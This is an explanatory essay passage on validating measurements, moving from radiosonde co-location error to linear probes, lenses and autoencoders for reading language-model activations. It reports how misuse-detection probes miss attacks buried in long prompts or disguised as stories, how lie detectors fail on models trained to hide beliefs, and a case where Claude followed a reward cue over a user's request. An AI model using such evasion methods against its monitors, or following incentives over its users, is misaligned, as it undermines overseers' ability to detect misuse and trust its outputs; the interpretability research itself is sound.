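The table does not account for the balloon drifting away from the air above the launch site. A balloon rising at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind is 400 metres downwind when it reaches a height of 200 metres, and 2 kilometres downwind when it reaches 1 kilometre. Figueira and colleagues report that their balloons in Chile had drifted about 100 kilometres by the time they burst, at a height of around 20 kilometres. The "vertical" profile from a radiosonde is therefore a set of readings along a sloping path, and the last may come an hour or more after the first.

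Even a perfect radiosonde would disagree with a perfect instrument on the ground, because the two measure air at different places and times. This disagreement is called *co-location error*. It also includes the difference between a sodar's ten-minute mean and a balloon's reading as it passes briefly through the same layer.

One way to avoid this problem is to hang several instruments from the same balloon, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) does when it compares radiosondes. Its latest campaign tested ten models at Lindenberg in 2022. According to Vaisala's *WMO has published Final Report of the WMO Upper-Air Instrument Intercomparison 2022* (2024), each model made 40 flights, and the operators had never used the systems before. MeteoSchweiz, the Swiss weather service, helped lead the campaign and says in its summary, *Wie gut sind Radiosonden* (2024), that all ten were good enough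 for routine use. All but one met the temperature requirements for weather forecasting, but differences of up to 4 degrees could appear after a flight through cloud.

Published accounts conflict on how many models met the forecasting requirements for humidity. MeteoSchweiz says all but two did. Meteorological Technology International's *WMO's Upper Air Instrument Intercomparison 2022 results revealed* (2023) quotes Ruud Dirksen, the head of GRUAN's lead centre, as saying that two did. MeteoSchweiz published its summary with the final report, so the article may have left out the words "all but". Dirksen also said the requirements for climate monitoring were very hard to meet, especially for humidity.

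The campaign's reference combined two independent GRUAN radiosonde products, so any error they shared would also be in the reference. Immler and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in a 2008 comparison at Lindenberg, where the radiosondes mostly agreed in the lower atmosphere.

### When do two readings disagree?

Two readings of the same quantity will almost never be identical, so a comparison needs a rule for how large a difference is acceptable. Immler and colleagues propose a simple one. If the readings are m1 and m2, with standard uncertainties u1 and u2, they agree when

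|m1 − m2| < k√(u1² + u2²),

with k set to 2. If the uncertainties are correct and the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone will break this rule about 4.5% of the time. Immler and colleagues call such pairs "significantly different". With k set to 3, chance breaks the rule only 0.27% of the time, and they call those pairs "inconsistent".

Suppose a sodar measures a wind speed of 8.0 ± 0.3 m/s and a balloon measures 9.5 ± 0.5 m/s. The difference is 1.5 m/s, and the combined uncertainty is √(0.09 + 0.25), or 0.58 m/s. The difference is more than twice the combined uncertainty (1.17 m/s), so the two readings are significantly different, though not inconsistent.

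This calculation assumes that both instruments measured the same air. Immler and colleagues mention co-location as a separate problem and leave it out of their formula, but it is easy to add as a third uncertainty, uc:

|m1 − m2| < k√(u1² + u2² + uc²).

If the wind typically differs by 0.7 m/s between the sodar's layer and the balloon's path, the combined uncertainty becomes √(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.49), or 0.91 m/s. Twice that is 1.82 m/s, so the readings now agree.

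The new term makes the test fairer but also weaker. Any co-location error above about 0.47 m/s would have turned this disagreement into agreement, and an engineer who wants a sodar to pass could easily find a reason to choose 0.7. The value should therefore come from other data, such as the typical difference between two masts the same distance apart, and the engineer should set it before seeing the result. Even then, passing the test does not show that the sodar is right, because it could have a bias of 1.5 m/s and still pass.

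Repeated launches help to distinguish the two possibilities. If all three errors were random and independent, the uncertainty in the average difference over 100 launches would be 0.09 m/s, so random error could hardly explain an average difference of 1.5 m/s. But co-location error isn't always random, because balloons always drift downwind. At a coastal site where the wind usually blows off the sea, they would usually sample air over land, and averaging would not remove the resulting difference.

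A large set of comparisons can also test the stated uncertainties. If far more than 4.5% of pairs are significantly different, either someone has missed a systematic error or the uncertainties are too small. If far fewer than 32% differ by more than one combined uncertainty, the stated uncertainties are probably too large. This second check is needed because an instrument can pass the basic test by having a wide error bar. A sodar reporting 8.0 ± 3 m/s, for example, would agree with a wide range of balloon readings. When only one instrument has a stated uncertainty, Immler and colleagues recommend setting the other's uncertainty to zero, which makes the test stricter. When neither has one, they say no meaningful test is possible.

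### Blurring the balloon's profile before comparing

A balloon can record much finer detail than most remote instruments. If a satellite instrument sees only broad layers, it will miss a thin moist one even when it is working perfectly, and a direct comparison would count this as an error. Rodgers and Connor (2003), in *Intercomparison of remote sounding instruments*, recommend first calculating what the remote instrument *should* have reported if the balloon's profile were true. The rule is

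smoothed profile = prior + A × (balloon profile − prior),

where A is the averaging kernel, which describes how the instrument's estimate responds to the true state. For a sodar, a rough equivalent is to average the balloon's wind readings over each of the sodar's layers.

In the earlier two-layer example, the prior was 5 units of gas in each layer, and every entry of A was 4/9. Suppose a balloon with a gas sensor correctly measures 4 units in the lower layer and 10 in the upper one. These values differ from the prior by −1 and +5, which add up to 4. Multiplying by 4/9 gives 1.78, and adding that to the prior gives a smoothed profile of 6.78 units in each layer, which exactly matches the remote instrument's estimate.

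The match is evidence that the instrument and its inversion are working as designed. If a fault had made the instrument read 16 instead of 14, its estimate would have been 7.67 in each layer. The gap of 0.89 is twice the typical effect of noise, so a few repeated comparisons would probably reveal the fault.

But the match doesn't show whether the instrument can tell the layers apart. The result would be the same if the balloon's values for the two layers were swapped. Someone who needs to know how much gas is in the upper layer still has an estimate that is 3.22 units too low, and it is the direct comparison, which looked unfair to the instrument, that reveals this error. A validation report should therefore include both comparisons, since the smoothed one tests whether the instrument meets its specification and the direct one tests whether that specification is good enough for the user.

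Comparing two remote instruments is harder, because both blur the truth and use priors. If two instruments measure only the total amount of gas and use the same prior, they will agree perfectly on how the gas is divided between the layers, but only because they share that prior. Rodgers and Connor warn that this happens whenever neither instrument measures some part of the state. They recommend testing for agreement only in the parts the instruments measure.

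Different priors, by contrast, make instruments appear to disagree. Suppose one instrument uses the prior of 5 and 5, which gives 6.78 and 6.78, and the second uses the earlier alternative of 3 and 7, which gave 4.78 and 8.78. Their estimates differ by 2 units in each layer. Rodgers and Connor's method converts both estimates to a common prior before comparing them. Converting the second estimate to the prior of 5 and 5 adds 2 units to the lower layer and subtracts 2 from the upper one, which gives 6.78 and 6.78.

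These effects can be large. Rodgers and Connor calculated how much carbon monoxide profiles from a satellite instrument called MOPITT should differ from those of a spectrometer on the ground. Even if both instruments worked as designed, their profiles would typically differ by about half as much as carbon monoxide naturally varies. Using the ground instrument's profile to simulate what MOPITT should report reduced the expected difference to about 20% of the natural variation, and comparing only the total amounts of gas reduced it to about 9%. They found only one combination of the raw signals worth comparing directly. Its expected difference was about 5.5%, so the most precise comparison tested just one number from the whole profile.

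## How well do trained probes read a language model's state?

Researchers who build a probe have no formula to start from, unlike the engineers who built the first sodars. They label a set of texts, collect the model's activations on those texts, and fit a rule to predict the labels from the activations.

### From labelled statements to a score

To train a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher might gather a few thousand statements, label each one, run them through the model and save one activation vector per statement from a chosen layer. Researchers commonly use the last token's vector because it can draw on the whole statement.

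The next step is to fit a direction w, which holds one weight for each number in the activation, and an offset b. The score for an activation x is

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

One way to get w is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Nguyen and colleagues did this with test and deployment prompts. Another way is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then picks a threshold above which a statement counts as true, and tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting.

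For longer texts, researchers also have to choose how to combine the tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In recognising high-stakes conversations, averaging the scores of all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.77 on new data, against 0.69 for the last token alone, probably because the evidence is spread through the conversation. The last token did better at detecting sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim). The replies in that dataset followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

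### A truth probe that has learned the topic

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 2 for statements about cities and 0 for statements about animals, and the second is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. By an oversight, every true statement in the training set is about a city and every false one is about an animal. The average activation is (2, 1) for the true statements and (0, 0) for the false ones, so the difference-of-means direction is w = (2, 1). With b = 0, the true training statements score 5 and the false ones score 0, and the researcher puts the threshold halfway, at 2.5.

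| Statement | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (2, 1) | 5 | true |
| False, about an animal | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| True, about an animal | (0, 1) | 1 | false |
| False, about a city | (2, 0) | 4 | true |

Held-out statements from the same source look like the top two rows, so the probe classifies them all correctly, as it would even if the activations contained no information about truth. On an equal mix of all four kinds, its accuracy falls to 50%, but its AUROC is still 0.75 because true statements outscore false ones in three of the four pairings.

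On statements about animals alone, the probe scores every true statement above every false one (an AUROC of 1), but it classifies them all as false because none reaches the threshold of 2.5. The ranking and the threshold can therefore fail separately.

When engineers calibrate a sodar against a mast, the mast's errors also carry over to the sodar. But they adjust only one slope in a formula from physics, and the formula applies at 25 m/s even if the wind never exceeded 15 m/s during calibration. A probe's weights, often several thousand, all come from labelled examples, and there is no guarantee that they work on other kinds of examples.

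A probe also learns the mistakes in its training labels. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) counted a model's answer as correct if it roughly matched a reference answer. When a question was ambiguous, the models often asked for clarification, which the matching rule marked as wrong. A probe trained on many such examples would partly learn to detect requests for clarification.

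### Can the probe learn random labels?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a way to study image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a model. In the network ResNet-50, a probe on the input failed to identify the object in 99% of pictures, while a probe on the last of the main layers failed in 31%.

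Alain and Bengio explain this by pointing out that later layers put information about the picture into a form that a linear classifier can use, although a layer can't add information that the previous layer didn't pass on. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time to escape only from the photograph. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible the information is.

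A more powerful probe can work out more of the answer itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). They then made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

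A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its grammar score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real labels.

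*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for always giving a word the same label, when a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

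Testing with random labels also wouldn't reveal that the probe detects topic. If the researcher shuffled the labels of the city and animal statements, topic would no longer predict the label and the probe's accuracy would fall to chance, so the original probe would look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being tested, but that follows only if nothing else in the data correlates with the label.

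A better control tests for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states would lead to success on a task. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were using information beyond position. For the topic probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels separately among cities and among animals. Each topic has only one label in the original data, so the shuffle would change nothing and the researcher would discover the problem.

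### "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether truth probes still worked when statements were negated with the word "not". They trained small neural-network probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on statements about scientific facts, a subject they had not been trained on, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of such statements. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

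A score below 50% suggests that the probes often gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Probes that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word had some effect. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes scored only 53 to 60% on the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

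*Truth is Universal* addresses this problem with a classifier that uses more than one direction, so that it can treat affirmative and negated statements separately. The classifier distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. But ordinary linear probes still have the problem. A September 2026 test on medical statements found that probes systematically rejected correct sentences containing an explicit negation.

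### One harmful request in a million tokens

AI companies have begun to use probes as monitors, because the model already produces the activations and scoring them takes very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Because real attacks are rare, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds.

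In one study, most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones, in which the harmful request came before, after or between entire codebases. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones.

The averaging explains much of this. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 200-token prompt that is half harmful averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is −0.999 and the probe misses them, even though its direction still separates harmful tokens from harmless ones perfectly.

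Taking the highest token scores instead of the average causes the opposite problem, too many false alarms. One probe of this kind missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. Among 900,000 tokens, a few are likely to score highly by chance. As a compromise, the team took a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens and used the highest average. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training another probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

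The new design solved only the problem of length. The same probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when used to classify the prompts directly, missed 14% of the first kind and 21% of the second. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by sending Flash the 8% of requests whose probe scores were least certain, though the error bars were wide.

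### Same medicine, different exam

When a probe fails on a new set of questions, the style, the subject and how the wrong answers were written may all have changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these effects. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, with its correct answer and one wrong answer. An AI model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet English.

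They trained linear probes on 400 of the textbook-style questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On the other 100, the average AUROC was 0.775. Shuffling the training labels reduced it to 0.488, about the same as guessing. The probes then lost the following amounts on average:

| What changed | Loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Question set (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
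| Question set (MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. To test whether the question format caused the drop, Mishra and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA while keeping the answers unchanged. The AUROC was 0.559 for the rewritten questions and 0.561 for the originals, so format was not the reason. They think the most likely cause is the way the exam's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it directly.

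The ranking in the table is not fully certain because the probes' layers were chosen in different ways. The 0.10 loss from writing style uses the layer that scored best on the test data for each style, while the probes for the other question sets kept the layer chosen on MedQA. Other ways of choosing the layer put the loss from writing style between 0.08 and 0.16. A change of style may therefore lower the score as much as the move to MMLU-medical does, though still less than the move to MedMCQA.

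Even where the probe still ranked statements well, its threshold often failed. For one model, the best threshold for the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. The probe's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average. On the two larger models, the probe ranked statements about as well as the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

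### Reading the difficulty instead of the answer

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked models whether their own programs were correct, then trained probes to predict whether the models' answers were right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a linear probe scored 0.76 on the programming language used in training and 0.67 on other languages. Scores fell further when the benchmark changed. A probe trained on contest-style puzzles scored 0.70 on new puzzles but 0.48 on practical tasks that use software libraries.

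They also tried to find the part of the activation that controls the verdict. They learned six directions in the activation. Copying the values along these directions from one run into another usually transferred the verdict. When the language changed, the score of a probe that read only those six directions fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Probes that read random sets of six directions scored much lower, at 0.48 to 0.61, so the advantage didn't come merely from using fewer numbers.

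However, much of this success came from recognising difficult problems. The AUROC compares programs written for different problems, and a model's verdicts are less reliable on some problems than on others, so a probe can score well by detecting which problem a program was written for. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every trained method, including the probe on the six directions, scored about 0.62 on a new language. Recognising difficult problems may be enough for deciding which ones need extra testing, but it is little help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

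### Why do some shifts hurt more than others?

Because the score is linear in the activation, a shift that changes an activation by a vector δ changes the score by w·δ. When δ is at right angles to w, the score stays the same. When δ is the same for every statement, every score moves by the same amount, so the AUROC is unchanged but the old threshold is wrong. The ranking gets worse when δ changes the scores of true and false statements differently. In the topic example, a set of unfamiliar cities would not harm the ranking, but a set that also included true statements about animals would.

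It is hard to predict how well a probe will work on new data from how different the wording looks. Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on 84 questions that patients had posted online, whose wording was further from the training data than that of either exam. The AUROC on the two larger models was still 0.68 and 0.70, much higher than on MedMCQA, but on the smaller models it was only 0.54 and 0.61.

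It is more useful to ask what else varied with the label in training and whether it still does. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on identical answers that followed instructions to be either honest or deceptive. The best score was 0.99 on a new dataset built the same way and 0.71 on role-playing dialogues, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed.

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from the data before training a probe. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained the probe to predict whether that word described the answer correctly. In a balanced dataset, neither the answer's style nor the added word alone predicts the label. On the original trivia set, probes trained on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels did better for two of the three models. On two new datasets, probes trained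 on the balanced labels did better in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b-it, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.77 on the trivia set to 0.65 and 0.54 on the new datasets, while the balanced probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and 0.65.

If the ordinary labels had encouraged shortcuts, we would expect this difference. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, which may explain part of it.

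Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used a task that rules out many shortcuts. Each prompt contained a list of eight nouns paired with eight actions, then distracting text, then a question about which action belonged to one of the nouns. The pairs were new and random in every prompt, so the noun alone gave no clue to the action. They used a linear probe to try to read the correct action from the model's activations.

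The best error detector compared the probe's reading with the model's answer. It raised the answer's score when the two agreed and lowered it when they disagreed, in proportion to the probe's confidence. The team fitted the probe once and kept it fixed while testing six models on unfamiliar vocabulary, different distracting text and different amounts of distracting text. Across the three changes, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.10 higher than that of the model's own confidence, compared with about 0.12 higher under the original conditions. When the team combined two changes, the detector lost its advantage on one of the six models.

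The detector had to use the disagreement between the probe and the model's answer, because the probe's confidence alone did no better than the model's. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible actions was a stronger competitor than the model's confidence. In the main test, on 16 models, it did almost as well as the new detector, and the difference was within the margin of error. The task is artificial, with one-word answers, so the result doesn't show that probes will stay reliable on ordinary documents.

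### Present, used or believed?

A probe's accuracy on held-out data supports the claim that a model's activations contain information about X, or about something correlated with X in those data. It does not support the further claims that the model uses this information to produce its output or that it believes the information. People often overlook these differences when they go from "a probe can read X" to "the model knows X".

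Ravulapalli and colleagues provide unusually good evidence that the information is present in a model's activations. They kept the list of pairs the same and changed only which noun the question asked about. A probe that detected only which words were in the list, or which came last, would have scored 12.5%. The trained probes averaged about 50%, and their outputs changed with the question. On questions the models got wrong, the probes still found the correct action about 32% of the time, so in some of those cases the right answer was readable from the activations.

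To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations. In eight models, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the activations towards the action the probe had read whenever that action differed from the model's answer. Average accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points, and pushes of the same size in random directions corrected fewer errors. This shows that a model can use a signal of this kind at the layer where the activations were changed, but not that it was doing so before the intervention. On the questions the model got wrong, the signal evidently hadn't determined the answer. The effect also varied widely, and in one model, pushing towards the correct action corrected only 18% of errors.

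A model's activations can also contain information about its accuracy that it apparently doesn't use when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured models' accuracy on each question by having them answer it 50 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy between test questions. Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence, but its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's. This evidence supports the claim that the model's activations predict its errors better than its stated confidence does, which is weaker than Miao and Ungar's claim that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to report it. As with the code probes, the accuracy probe may be partly detecting how hard a question is.

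Conversely, a direction can control a model's output without reliably indicating whether that output is correct. In gpt-oss-20b, the other model that Campos and colleagues studied, copying values along six learned directions transferred the verdict 91 to 95% of the time at some layers. But when the programming language changed, a probe on those directions was barely better than chance at predicting whether the verdict was right.

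Whether a model appears to use a direction found by a probe depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Bajwa and Poesio added a high-stakes direction to the activations for new conversations. This strongly changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the stakes were high, but hardly changed the replies it wrote. The direction found by logistic regression had been the best detector of high stakes, but adding the difference between the average activations for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations changed the judgement more.

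Belief is harder to test, partly because the labels record whether a statement is true in the world, whereas a belief probe should also follow the model's mistakes. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should mark that statement as true, but the usual test would count this as an error. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may pick up the model's own judgement, which would help explain why they fail to identify factual errors in new data. In its experiments, the probes' readings predicted whether a model would retract a wrong answer. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may instead track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

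Levinstein and Herrmann think it is an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs, but they argue that anything worth calling a belief should behave sensibly under logical operations. A model that believes a statement should reject its negation, so a probe that labels both true is probably not reading a belief. Passing this test is not enough, since a database of facts could pass it too. The probe's reading would also have to predict what the model does in varied situations, including when it has a reason to say something else.

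Probes have difficulty with those situations. Britain's AI Security Institute describes tests of lie detectors on 31 models that researchers had prompted to lie. Detection was better on more capable models. The researchers also tested 13 models they had trained to hold hidden beliefs, so that they knew what the detectors should find. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on those models.

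## Can a model's activations be translated into words?

A probe can detect only properties for which someone has labelled examples. Researchers have built two kinds of tool for investigators who don't yet know what to look for. A *lens* turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. A *verbalizer* is a second language model that describes the activation in sentences.

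### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

To turn its final vector into probabilities for the next token, a language model first rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h).

The highest-scoring words are the ones the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

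*J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model presumably had to identify the animal before continuing with "eight legs". In the lower layers examined, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

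The logit lens treats all layers as if they used the same coordinates, so that a direction that stands for "spider" in the last layer also stands for it in the tenth. This is roughly true near the end of a model, but in earlier layers the readings often become meaningless. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens*, which corrects for differences between layers by fitting a separate linear map for each one, bringing the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output.

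That makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer, but an investigator wants to know what the model has computed at each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Gurnee and colleagues, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. On the spider prompt, it might show "eight" at a layer where the model has so far computed only "spider".

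This happens because the fitting relies on correlation. Suppose one extra unit of "spider" at this token raises the final score for "eight" by 0.1, and one extra unit of "legs" at another token raises it by 1. If the two always rise and fall together in the training text, a map that takes only "spider" as input will give it a weight of 1.1, eleven times its real effect.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, published in July 2026, measures the effect itself. Imagine changing one number in an activation very slightly and rerunning the later layers. Every number in the final vector may change a little, both at that token and at later ones. The table of all these responses is a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts of generic text:

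J(n) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t).

Here h(n, t) is the activation at layer n and token t. The average runs over prompts, over tokens t, and over every token t′ from t onwards. The lens then reads an activation as

scores = W · norm(J(n) · h).

Setting J(n) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, a stronger "spider" signal makes "eight" more likely, but in most texts it mainly makes the model more likely to mention spiders at some point. The lens therefore ranks words by how strongly an activation would tend to make the model say them, now or later, in an ordinary context. On the Gemma prompt, the lens's top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, earlier than the logit lens found "spider".

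As with probes, the team had to intervene to test whether the model used the information the lens revealed. The Jacobian lens assigns each word a direction in the space of activations. To swap "spider" for "ant", the team measured how much of each direction an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. In a poem where the lens had shown "fight" as the upcoming rhyme, swapping it for "light" also changed the preceding word, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

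These swaps often fail. In a systematic test reported in *J-Space*, swaps such as France for China produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

Other experiments looked for content that Claude did not write. In one, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while under instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange". When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2, the readings moved from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven" in successive layers. Telling Claude to ignore a topic also made words for it appear in the readings more often than giving no instruction. These results are evidence of unspoken content, but weaker evidence that Claude controls it, because mentioning a topic sometimes had almost as much effect as asking Claude to focus on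 it.

The lens captures only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing one concept's first part with another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in 5%.

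The small part that the lens captures matters a great deal for what the model can report, but the model also uses information outside it. When researchers replaced Spanish with French in that part, Claude was asked for an author who wrote in the language of a passage and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the same passage.

### What an outside reviewer accepted

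Anthropic invited several commentaries on the paper, including one from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared format and that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens at finding them. He is only somewhat persuaded that it will be useful in practice, and he takes no strong position on the paper's comparison with theories of human consciousness.

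Nanda also points out that most of the lens's improvement over the logit lens came from including effects on later tokens. In the paper's own tests, versions that considered only the current token did just slightly better than the logit lens.

When Nanda's team tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, the multilingual tests worked but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model was weaker. In questions that required two facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. If "France" and "Paris" have similar directions, replacing "France" may partly replace "Paris" as well, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model reasoned from one to the other. Nanda suspects that his team's questions were too easy, and says Anthropic's results on harder questions are evidence against this overlap being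 the explanation there.

He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, so it is better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the best version of the lens reached a median AUROC of 0.717 when tested against a planted state.

The logit lens needs only the assumption that a model's intermediate layers use the same coordinates as its final layer. The tuned lens needs text to fit its maps, and the Jacobian lens needs text to average over, although 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. All three lenses also need a person, or another model, to interpret a list of disconnected words.

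The model's vocabulary limits what any of these lenses can express. Nanda's team found that ambiguous sentences in Qwen often brought up single Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". If a model with a mainly English vocabulary had the same concept, a lens might have no single word for it.

### Describing an activation, then rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in sentences rather than single words. It trains two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

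If h is the original activation and h′ the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of |h − h′|². The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − m|²),

where m is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and rebuilding from the description gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

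The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. The score measures only the accuracy of the reconstruction, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising.

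To prevent this, the team first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The team then trained both copies on these guesses before the main training began, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The system therefore relies on much more outside information than a lens does. Claude's guesses act as a prior on what a description should look like, and the verbalizer's own knowledge of the world also influences what it writes.

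Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one description to test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some other endings were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

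Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not added the word "odd". But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

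### How many of the claims are true?

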